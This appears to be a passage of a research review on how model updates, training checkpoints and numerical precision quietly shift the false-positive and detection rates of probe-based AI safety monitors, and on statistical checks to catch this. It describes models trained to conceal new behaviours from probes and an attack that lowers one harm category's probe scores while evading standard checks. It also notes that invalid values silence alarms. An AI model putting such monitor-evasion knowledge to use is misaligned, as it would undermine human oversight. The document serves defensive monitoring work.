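Damage to the probe may not explain all of the drop on Qwen, because the model's answers changed too. The model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before fine-tuning and 53% after. If the model now treats fiction as real, a good truth probe should show this, which would lower its AUROC against the facts even if the probe still worked. To separate the two causes, an operator would need test cases where the update should not have changed the model's answers, such as simple arithmetic.

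Llama's answers also changed a lot, even though its probe ranked things almost as well as before. The gap between the probe's average scores for real and made-up things fell from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points, so a threshold in the middle of the old gap could easily be wrong for the new one.

Further training can also restore a probe's ranking. Nutter and colleagues next used example conversations to train the models to conceal their new behaviours. With one training method, the probe's AUROC on Qwen rose from 0.65 to 0.91, higher than before any fine-tuning. With another, it rose only to 0.75. The losses from successive updates therefore aren't additive, so an operator can't estimate the current loss from the number of updates since the probe was trained.

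### Checkpoints within pre-training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout pre-training (the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text). In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on an early checkpoint works on later ones. Their probe predicts whether the model will solve a given task in general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning or coding.

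A probe trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B had an AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the final one, more than a million steps later. That was less than 0.03 below the 0.778 that a probe trained at step 1,400,000 scored on the final checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, the AUROC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2,627,000.

This is less encouraging for safety monitors than it looks, because the probe is a small neural network that reads every layer. A linear probe did far worse, with an AUROC of 0.58 even at the checkpoint it was trained on. The AUROC of a second design, which trains an adapter on the model's own weights, fell from 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 at the end of training.

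The stable probe may also have learned mainly which questions are hard, which changes little during training. In an experiment that supports this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to one checkpoint's weights until its average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29. Probes still ranked the questions by how likely the model was to solve them, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.76, but the one trained on the original checkpoint badly overestimated the average score at 0.46.

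### Batch size and numerical precision

Hidden states can change even when the weights stay the same, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. The order often depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size), which varies with traffic.

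In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much this matters for probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The study used batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and the number formats float32 (32 bits), bfloat16 and float16 (16 bits each). The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri ran the same inputs under two configurations and counted how often a probe's verdict changed.

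| Token the probe reads | Verdicts changed | Where the generated tokens matched | Where they differed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | – | – | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the probe's verdicts changed when it read the prompt. The rate was much higher during generation, almost entirely because the models had written different text. When two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may differ. With bfloat16, changing the batch size made the two runs' text differ by the 20th token in 25% of cases. With float32, no tokens differed and none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

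The ranking hardly moved, with AUROC changing by at most 0.0005. About as many verdicts switched in one direction as in the other, and because most of these switches cancel out, the changes in accuracy in the last column are also small. To find out how many individual decisions depend on the server's configuration, an operator has to compare them one by one.

These tasks were easier than most safety monitoring, and Khatri expects probes with strict false-alarm limits to be more affected. Production servers also use larger batches. Nearest-neighbour scores may be more sensitive to batch size than probes are, since changing it in bfloat16 altered on average about 5% of each prompt's ten nearest neighbours.

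If an operator tests an update by having the old and new models each write their own answers, a change in probe scores could come from the new text or from the new hidden states. Running both models on the same stored answers rules out the text as a cause. Stored answers also help when investigating an old alarm, because generating the answer again may produce different text and no alarm.

Gemma 3 4B produced values above 65,504, the largest number float16 can represent, and most of the recorded hidden states became "not a number". Under standard computer arithmetic, checking whether such a value is at or above a threshold always returns false. A monitor that doesn't check for invalid values would therefore stop raising alarms, and its false-positive rate would be zero.

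## What model updates do to the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold

After a model update, a frozen probe can rank prompts as well as before and still raise several times as many false alarms. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and harmful scores one with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 75% of harmful prompts. If an update turns every score $s$ into $a + bs$, where $b$ is positive, the new false-positive rate is

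$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{2.326-a}{b}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ has the same meaning as before. The table shows a few cases.

| New score | False positives | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ (no change) | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| $s + 0.5$ | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| $1.2s$ | 2.6% | 86% | 0.983 |
| $0.5 + 1.2s$ | 6.4% | 93% | 0.983 |
| $s - 0.5$ | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |

On the service with a million benign requests a day, the fourth case raises daily false alarms from 10,000 to 64,000. The last case lowers them to 2,400, but the monitor misses 43% of harmful requests instead of 25%. The AUROC is the same in every case because none of these changes alters the order of the scores.

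*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) compares this kind of shift with a real loss of signal, using 1,200 artificial examples. Shifting every score left the AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered the AUROC by up to 0.13. A stable AUROC therefore rules out a loss of signal but not a shift in the scores.

Something similar can happen without a probe. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model that decides whether to approve commands. After quantization, the AUROC of its decision scores fell from 0.895 to 0.830, while the share of dangerous commands it approved rose from about 41% to 89%. The lower AUROC means the ranking got worse, but that alone doesn't suggest such a large rise in approvals.

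### From base models to chat models

Shire and Kim give the most detailed measurements of this effect on hidden-state probes. Their probes detect harmful prompts, using labelled examples from two public datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. They kept each probe and its 1% threshold fixed through 16 updates and tested two of the updates on both datasets, which gives the 18 comparisons mentioned earlier.

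The first group covers six base models and their chat versions, plus one update from an older base model to a newer one. The ratio in the table is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it.

| Update | Dataset | Ratio | Harmful prompts caught | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to chat | Aegis | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | −0.0058 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | −0.0039 |
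| Gemma 2 9B to chat | Aegis | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | +0.0014 |
| Llama 3 8B to chat | Aegis | 2.4 | 42% → 54% | +0.0048 |
| Llama 3 8B to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 70% → 80% | +0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to chat | Aegis | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | +0.0042 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to chat | Aegis | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | +0.0040 |
| OLMo 2 7B to chat | Aegis | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | +0.0043 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | Aegis | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | −0.0002 |

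The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons. The first row is the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier. Its ratio is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 splits of the benign prompts.

The probes also caught more harmful prompts after every update in this group. But the AUROC hardly changed, so an operator could probably have achieved a similar trade-off on the old model by lowering the threshold. In effect, each update shifted the balance between catching harmful prompts and raising false alarms without an operator deciding to, and for Mistral the shift produced about 15 times as many false alarms.

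The increase also appeared at other layers and with nonlinear probes. Every model had a layer where the false-positive rate at least tripled, and in one case it rose 54-fold. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the rate at least doubled in seven of the nine comparisons, while the AUROC moved by at most 0.0079. Running the same Mistral weights on two types of GPU had almost no effect, changing the false-positive rate by at most 0.3% of its value at any layer.

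### Updates to chat models

The second group has four new chat model releases and five steps within post-training. The steps cover supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; and a final stage. All nine comparisons use WildGuardMix.

| Update | Ratio | Harmful prompts caught | Change in AUROC | Prompt format |
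|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | −0.0043 | Same |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | −0.0006 | Changed |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | −0.0040 | Changed |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | −0.0010 | Same |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | +0.0030 | Changed |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | +0.0004 | Same |
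| OLMo 2 7B, DPO to final | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.0000 | Same |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 83% → 78% | −0.0007 | Same |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO to final | 0.91 | 83% → 81% | −0.0001 | Same |

Six of the nine thresholds still worked reasonably well after the update, and two at least doubled their false-positive rate. The Mistral update is the most worrying result in the study because detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. On the example service, false alarms would also drop, from 10,000 a day to about 550, and an operator with no labelled harmful prompts might conclude that the update had made the monitor more precise.

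The prompt format stayed the same, so it can't explain that failure. But the release also changed how the model encodes each token's position and removed a limit on how far back each token can attend. Shire and Kim didn't separate the effects of these settings from those of the new weights. A single such case isn't enough to estimate how often an update makes a monitor too permissive.

### Why the two groups differ

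Together, the tables suggest that the change in the false-positive rate depends on the starting model. The rate at least doubled in nine of the ten comparisons that began with a base model, but in only one of the eight that began with a model that had already had some post-training. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B that found the same tendency with a 5% threshold.

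But these data barely separate the effect of the starting model from that of the prompt format. The chat models in the first group read raw text without the template they were trained with, which could itself shift the scores. The one base model in the second group changed format during the update. A deployed chat service would keep using its template, so the second group is closer to what an operator would experience.

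The token matters too, as the Llama update showed earlier. When Shire and Kim trained probes on the last token of the templated prompt, none of the second group's thresholds failed closed and three failed open. The false-positive rate fell to about half its old value for Llama, a quarter for Qwen and a twentieth for Mistral. The same update can therefore cause too many alarms or too few, depending on the choice of token and layer.

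The count of eight out of nine is also less reliable than it looks. Shire and Kim chose the twofold cut-off after seeing some of the first group's scores, and they didn't select that group's models by a rule fixed in advance. In four of the ten comparisons where the rate at least doubled, the ratio fell below 2 for some splits of the benign prompts. The Mistral and Gemma results don't depend on the cut-off, since their ratios were above 4 in nearly every split.

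None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters. Much larger production models may behave differently, and their developers haven't published comparable measurements.

### Changes in the mean and spread

Most of the change in the false-positive rate comes from two simple properties of the benign scores, their mean and standard deviation. Shire and Kim tested this with what they call a two-moment model. It takes each benign prompt's old score $x$ and rescales it:

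$$\tilde f(x) = \mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those after it. The share of rescaled scores at or above the threshold is the estimated new false-positive rate. In the opening example, where the update turns $s$ into $0.5 + 1.2s$, this estimate would be exact. The scores don't need to follow a bell curve, because rescaling keeps the shape of the old distribution, but the estimate fails if the update changes that shape.

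For the second group, Shire and Kim wrote down their predictions before they had any test scores. They checked seven layers for each of the nine updates, which gives 63 cases. The table shows how often each explanation's prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change. A case "moved" if its false-positive rate changed by more than that factor.

| Cases | Assume no change | Shift in mean only | Mean and spread |
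|---|---|---|---|
| Second group, all 63 | 41 | 46 | 57 |
| Second group, the 22 that moved | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| First group, the 120 that moved | 0 | 32 | 103 |

The 90% success rate for the second group is less impressive than it looks, because assuming no change would have been right 65% of the time. The last two rows are more informative because they cover only the cases where the false-positive rate changed. In those cases, the mean and spread together accounted for the change 77% of the time in the second group and 86% in the first. The shift in the mean alone accounted for it only 41% and 27% of the time, respectively, so an operator who corrected only the average score would often still have the wrong false-positive rate.

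The statistical model explains the change but can't forecast it, because it uses the updated language model's scores on the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates. Still, the result suggests that updates mostly shift and stretch the scores. Shire and Kim also trained new probes on the updated models. These ranked prompts about as well as the old probes had on the old models, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.002.

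### Safety fine-tuning and general fine-tuning

The released updates differ in too many ways to show what kind of training shifts the scores. Shire and Kim therefore fine-tuned one base model, Mistral 7B v0.1, with LoRA on three public datasets. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, while PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless are meant to make models safer. After 25, 100 and 400 training steps of each run, they measured the absolute difference between the false-positive rate and its 1% target, averaged across layers.

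| Fine-tuning data | Typical error, 25 steps | Typical error, 100 steps | Rise in detection at 25, 100 and 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 | 4, 3 and 3 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | factor of 10 | factor of 4.6 | 27, 11 and 19 points |
| HH-harmless | factor of 14 | factor of 6.7 | 38, 22 and 21 points |

With these sample sizes, sampling error alone would put the rate off target by a factor of roughly 1.4, so training on Alpaca may have barely changed it. Both safety datasets changed it a lot. With all three datasets, the shortest runs moved the rate furthest from its target, so an operator can't assume that a brief round of safety training is too small to matter.

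A probe responds only to movement along its own direction. If the average benign hidden state moves a distance $\lVert d\rVert$ at an angle $\theta$ to that direction, the average score changes in proportion to

$$\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta$$

After 25 steps on HH-harmless, $\lVert d\rVert$ was 59 and $\cos\theta$ was 0.059, so the hidden states moved about 3.5 units toward the probe's harmful side. (Shire and Kim measure distance after dividing each number in the hidden state by its standard deviation.) For PKU-SafeRLHF, they moved about 2.1 units toward that side. Alpaca moved the hidden states 29 units in total, about half as far as HH-harmless, but $\cos\theta$ was −0.001, so the movement toward the harmful side was almost zero. Even in the safety runs, nearly all the movement was in directions that the probe ignores, but the total shift was so large that the small remainder multiplied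 the false alarms.

Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts toward the harmful side of the probe, though they don't claim to have shown the cause. This interpretation would fit the increases they found between base and chat models, since chat models' post-training usually includes some safety training. The evidence comes from a single base model and one training run per dataset. As described earlier, HH-harmless also overlaps with the test prompts, but PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't, and its results show the same pattern.

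### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

The false-positive rate can change much more for the people most likely to trigger a false alarm than it does overall. Shire and Kim applied the same probes and thresholds to the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. The table compares the change on these prompts with the change on ordinary benign prompts.

| Update | Ratio, ordinary benign prompts | Ratio, safe XSTest prompts |
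|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to chat (Aegis) | 17.4 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B to chat | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 1.03 | 2.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.27 |

The Phi and Qwen rows are the most worrying because false alarms on alarming-sounding questions more than doubled, yet an operator who checked only ordinary benign prompts would have found almost no change. Phi's probe also flagged more of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but the share rose only from 55% to 59%. New prompt formats could explain the Qwen and OLMo results, but Phi's format stayed the same.

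These ratios can correspond to a large share of prompts. The probe at layer 16 flagged 5.3% of safe XSTest prompts on Mistral 7B v0.1, and 48.0% after the model became a chat model. Such prompts are more common in XSTest than in ordinary traffic, but a service for security staff or nurses might receive many of them.

Tsatsos found a similar increase with a different threshold, the probe's default of a 50% probability that a prompt is unsafe. Between 38% and 68% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts scored above it on the distilled successors, up from the 29% to 42% already reported for the base models.

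### A looser target

The relative change in the false-positive rate depends on the target. In the opening example, where the update turns $s$ into $0.5 + 1.2s$, a threshold set for 5% false positives would give 17%, about 3.4 times the target. The 1% threshold gives 6.4 times its target, and a 0.1% threshold would give about 15 times. Benign scores become rare quickly in the upper tail of a bell curve, so the same shift adds proportionally more false alarms at a stricter threshold.

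Shire and Kim's results follow this pattern. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons at a 1% target and in 5 at a 5% target, and the same Mistral update failed open at both. But the five comparisons that no longer count as failures at 5% still had ratios of 1.6 to 1.8. A looser target can also add more false alarms even when the ratio is lower. For Llama 3 8B on Aegis, the ratio was 2.4 at the 1% target and 1.8 at the 5% target, but the number of extra false alarms per million benign requests rose from about 14,000 to about 39,000.

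A looser target also makes the change easier to distinguish from sampling error, because more benign scores determine the threshold. Shire and Kim found that, of the seven first-group updates tested on Aegis, two made the threshold miss its target by clearly more than before when the target was 1%, and six did when it was 5%. Less sampling error can't fully explain this difference, because for Llama 3.1 the average error beyond what sampling would cause was also slightly larger at 5%, and they don't know why.

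### Why the AUROC losses are smaller than Duan's

The near-constant AUROCs are hard to reconcile with Duan's results, in which fine-tuning often damaged the ranking. Duan's fine-tunes aren't quite comparable to the released chat models, which were trained for much longer and by other methods. Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs are a closer match to Duan's, and both studies used adapters of the same size.

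| | Shire and Kim | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in AUROC after LoRA | −0.009 | −0.037 |
| Fine-tuned models | Mistral 7B v0.1 (base) | Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B (chat) |
| What the probes detect | Harmful prompts | Four different properties |
| Tokens read | Average over all tokens | Last token |
| Layers | The best one | Six fixed layers |
| Prompts used to train each probe | 3,200 | About 600 at most |

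Some of these differences probably contribute to the gap. When Shire and Kim switched to the last token for their second group of released updates, the loss in AUROC rose from zero to 0.048 for the OLMo base model and from 0.004 to 0.019 for Qwen. It stayed small for the other updates. At layers other than the best one, some AUROCs in the first group fell by as much as 0.106, but in most comparisons no layer lost as much as 0.05. Neither the choice of token nor the choice of layer seems to have a large enough effect to explain the whole gap.

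The number of training prompts might matter as well. With 600 prompts and several thousand numbers in each hidden state, a probe can easily rely on incidental features that an update might disturb. Shire and Kim also restricted the size of their probes' weights much more strongly than standard software does by default. With the default setting, the largest loss at any layer was 0.157 instead of 0.106. No one has tested whether either factor explains Duan's losses.

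The large losses that Bakker and Louizos found with XSTest probes, described earlier, make the results harder to explain. Shire and Kim compare their results with both studies and conclude that they can't separate the effects of the model, data, task and amount of training. Testing both kinds of probe on the same fine-tuned models would help separate them.

Some of Shire and Kim's results also come close to Duan's cut-off for a large drop, which is a fall of 0.05 in AUROC. The largest fall in the 18 main comparisons was 0.0058. With last-token probes, however, the average fall for the OLMo update was as much as 0.047 after 25 steps on HH-harmless, and one of the five probes in that run lost 0.055.

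The studies disagree about ranking, not about thresholds. Duan recorded how many harmful prompts a probe catches at a 1% or 5% false-positive rate, but not how the false-positive rate changes if the old threshold is kept. On the fine-tuned models in that study, the probe could therefore have had both a worse ranking and a misplaced threshold.

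## Checking whether a baseline still holds after a change

The most direct way to check a threshold after a change is to run stored benign prompts through the changed model and count how many score at or above the threshold. If 10 of 1,000 prompts raised an alarm before the change and 35 do so afterwards, the false-positive rate has risen from 1% to about 3.5%. Shire and Kim recommend running this check, which needs no new labels, after every update.

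The operator should run the prompts through the live system, with its current template, system prompt and numerical precision, and confirm that every score is a valid number. A change of one alarm per thousand prompts means little, since rounding alone can cause it. It makes sense to keep a separate count for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because their false-positive rate can double while the overall rate hardly moves.

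To measure the false-positive rate, the operator needs benign prompts that weren't used to set the old threshold. The original prompts can reveal a change in the rate but not its value, because the operator chose the threshold so that exactly 1% of them would reach it.

### How many prompts a check needs

The US standards agency gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect a change in a proportion, in NIST's *Sample sizes required*:

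$$N \ge \frac{(z_\alpha d_0+z_\beta d_1)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}, \qquad d_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the old rate, $p_1$ is the new one, and $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the standard deviations of a single yes-or-no result at those rates. The chance of reporting a change when there is none is $\alpha$, and the chance of detecting a real one, called the power, is $1-\beta$. A standard normal variable exceeds $z_\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ with probability $\beta$. To tell a 2% rate from a 1% rate with $\alpha$ at 5% and 80% power, looking only for increases, the operator needs

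$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.0995+0.842\times 0.14}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 793$$

or about 800 benign prompts. A rise to 3% takes only about 240 prompts, but a rise to 1.5% takes about 2,800. A fall to 0.5%, which could mean that the monitor is missing more attacks, takes about 2,000.

The formula assumes that the count follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true when the expected count is eight. An exact calculation for 800 prompts puts the cut-off at 14 alarms. If the true rate were 2%, the count would reach that cut-off only about 73% of the time. NIST also gives a correction that adds 100 prompts here, which brings the chance of reaching the cut-off close to 80%.

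### Testing detection

The operator can't tell from benign prompts whether the monitor still catches harmful ones. They should also run labelled positives that were not used to train the probe, and compare the share the monitor catches before and after the change. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 75% to 65% takes about 125 positives, and detecting a fall from 75% to 55% takes about 32.

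These positives should cover each kind of harm separately, as an attack by Shire and Kim shows. They trained updates that lowered a probe's scores for one category of harmful prompts while keeping the model's behaviour close to that of an ordinary update. The attack succeeded in three of five training runs for one of the three targeted categories. Detection in that category fell by at least 10 percentage points, but neither the AUROC nor the benign scores moved enough to trigger a check.

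Shire and Kim then tried a check that uses 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category and raises an alarm if detection falls far enough in any category. At the stronger of two attack settings, it flagged all eight models whose detection in the targeted category had fallen by at least 10 points, even with a recalculated threshold. It raised no false alarms in 603 tests on clean updates, but they chose its cut-off to guarantee this. They also designed the check after seeing the attack's results and didn't test an attacker who knew about it. Only five of nine estimates of the loss in detection were within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure. The check covers only the categories in its set, and an attacker who learns the prompts could avoid changing their scores.

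### How accurate the checks are

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 cases, taken from measuring the nine comparisons in their first group at every second layer. They called a case damaged if its false-positive rate on separate benign prompts at least doubled or at least halved. On average, about 103 of the 156 cases were damaged.

One of these checks estimates the false-positive rate without counting alarms. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the stored benign prompts' scores, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ on the old model and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ on the new one, and treats both sets of scores as bell curves. For a threshold $T$, the estimated ratio of the new rate to the old one is

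$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\left((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\right)}{1-\Phi\left((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\right)}$$

Shire and Kim average this ratio over five training runs of the probe, and the check flags an update if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It flags the update in the earlier example, which turns each score $s$ into $0.5+1.2s$, because $G$ is 6.4.

| Check | What it compares | Damaged cases flagged | Other cases cleared |
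|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | Mean and spread of benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | Benign prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Whole distribution of benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule | Ranking of labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule flags an update if the AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. It flagged only two of the 156 cases, so it is almost useless for this purpose.

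The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. It caught the most damage but also flagged nearly half of the undamaged cases, because it responds to changes anywhere in the distribution. Suppose an update raises every score in the bell-curve example by 0.16 standard deviations. With 1,000 prompts, the largest gap is about 0.064, just above the test's usual 5% cut-off of 0.061. But the false-positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.5%, which many operators would tolerate.

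Shire and Kim also tried average thresholded confidence, which estimates a model's performance from its confidence on unlabelled inputs. It flagged only 47.9% of the damaged cases. But it ranked the 156 cases slightly better than the estimated rate did, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952, so a different cut-off would probably have caught much more of the damage.

The estimated rate and the direct count performed almost equally well, and the published figures have no error ranges, so the choice between them depends mainly on how many prompts the operator has. With 200 prompts and a 1% target, the direct count relies on about two alarms, while the estimate uses all 200 scores. Shire and Kim found that the estimate separated damaged from undamaged cases better with that many prompts.

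The estimate can go wrong when the scores don't follow a bell curve. In another test, Shire and Kim shifted all the updated scores up or down by fixed amounts. The estimated-rate check still caught 95.1% of the damaged cases, but it cleared only 56.8% of the others. At least 80% of its false alarms came from downward shifts, where direct counting raised fewer false alarms. Most of the benign score distributions had more very high scores than a bell curve would, which could make the formula exaggerate a fall in the rate, but the comparisons with the most such scores didn't have the largest errors. With several thousand prompts, an operator should rely on the direct count.

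Both checks make mistakes even at their best. Many of these are probably borderline cases, where a true ratio of 1.9 or 2.1 can be measured on either side of the cut-off by chance. The 156 cases also overlap heavily, because they include up to 22 layers of the same model. All of them come from updates to base models.

### Why similar hidden states aren't enough

An operator might instead compare the old and new hidden states directly. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

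$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' hidden states for the same prompts, with one row per prompt and each column's mean subtracted. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means the two sets of hidden states have the same shape, apart from rotation and overall scale.

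The false-positive rate roughly tripled after the update from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, even though the two models' internal states were almost identical by CKA (the lowest value at any layer was 0.993). For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the lowest CKA was still 0.918.

This can happen because of how CKA is calculated. It subtracts the means, which removes any shift that affects all prompts equally. If an update moves every hidden state by the same vector and this raises the probe's score by 0.5, CKA is still exactly 1, but the false-positive rate in the bell-curve example rises from 1% to 3.4%. Rotating all the hidden states also leaves CKA at 1, even though a frozen probe would then read the wrong direction. Finally, CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, so it can miss a change along a low-variance direction that the probe depends on.

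### Predicting which monitors to check first

An operator with many monitors may want to know which ones an update is most likely to damage. Duan trained predictors to estimate the change in a frozen probe's AUROC before anyone tests the updated model. The predictors' inputs include the kind of update, the model, the monitor and the layer. They also include the old probe's AUROC and detection rates, the size of its weights, and the distance between the two classes' average hidden states.

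Duan compared these predictors with look-up tables, which give the average loss in similar earlier cases, such as those with the same update and layer. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the predictor ranked all the cases correctly. Each test excluded one group entirely from the training data.

| Left out of training | Best look-up table | Best predictor | Gain |
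|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One language model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

The predictor beat Duan's preset margin of 0.05 in three of the four tests. It did worst on an unfamiliar language model, which is unsurprising because the study had only two models. Most of the predictive power came from basic facts about the case, such as the update and the layer. Those facts alone gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding all the measurements raised it to 0.703.

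Retesting the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUROC drops than simpler selection methods did. But the untested cases can still include some large drops, and Duan writes that the predictor must not replace measurement.

The predictor is also unsuited to setting a threshold, because it forecasts AUROC, which can barely change while false alarms rise fifteenfold. Operators have little reason to predict the false-positive rate, because measuring it takes little computation. Running the stored prompts through the model once can provide hidden states for every monitor. The predictor could be more useful for deciding which monitors need new labelled positives, because people have to collect and check those.

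### Watching live traffic

Stored prompts can't reveal a change in what users ask for, so the operator also has to watch live traffic, which has no labels. A simple method is to plot the daily share of requests that raise an alarm on a control chart. With an average share $\bar p$ and $n$ requests a day, the usual limits are

$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

The multiplier of 3 is also the default in the guide to the statistics program JMP, *Control Limits for P and NP Charts* (2021). With a 1% alarm share, the limits are 0.06% and 1.94% for a service with 1,000 requests a day, but 0.97% and 1.03% for one with a million. Ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends could easily push the share outside the narrower limits, so a large service should base its limits on how much the share has varied from day to day. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*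 (2025) recommends limits that change over time so that the chance of a false alarm stays constant as conditions vary.

Control charts are slow to detect small, lasting changes because they judge each day separately. A cumulative-sum test adds the evidence up over time. *CUSP* (2026), which applies one to warnings for off-road vehicles, uses this rule:

$$C_t=\max(0,\,C_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

For a monitor, $z_t$ would be the day's alarm share, measured in standard deviations above normal. The allowance $k$ keeps small random variations from building up, and the test raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit $h$. With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, one unusual day at $z=3$ raises the sum to 2.5, and five ordinary days at $z=0$ bring it back to zero. A lasting rise of one standard deviation adds 0.5 a day on average, so the sum reaches the limit after about ten days.

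A control chart would take about 44 days to detect the same rise if the daily shares followed a bell curve. This is consistent with a 1976 comparison, cited in JMP's *Example of a Two-Sided CUSUM Chart*, which found that cumulative sums detect a change of this size about four times as fast. Operators can choose $k$ and $h$ by the average run length, which the documentation for SAS, another statistics program, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. This number should be high when nothing has changed and low after a real shift. A second sum that uses $-z_t$ can detect a fall in the daily share of alarms.

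Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day causes another problem. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 30 independent tests have a 79% chance of at least one. A betting test avoids this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the version that Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes, imaginary wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied after each observation $T_t$ by

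$$1+\lambda_t(T_t-\mu_0)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the normal average and $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen in advance. If nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Suppose $T_t$ is 1 for a request that raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, with $\mu_0=0.01$ and $\lambda_t=1.01$. Each alarm then doubles the wealth, and each request without one reduces it by about 1%. If the alarm share rises to 2%, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 770 requests. The guarantee depends on knowing $\mu_0$, which in practice the operator has to estimate. On a busy service it makes sense to set $\mu_0$ at the highest acceptable alarm share, or the test will soon detect changes too small to matter.

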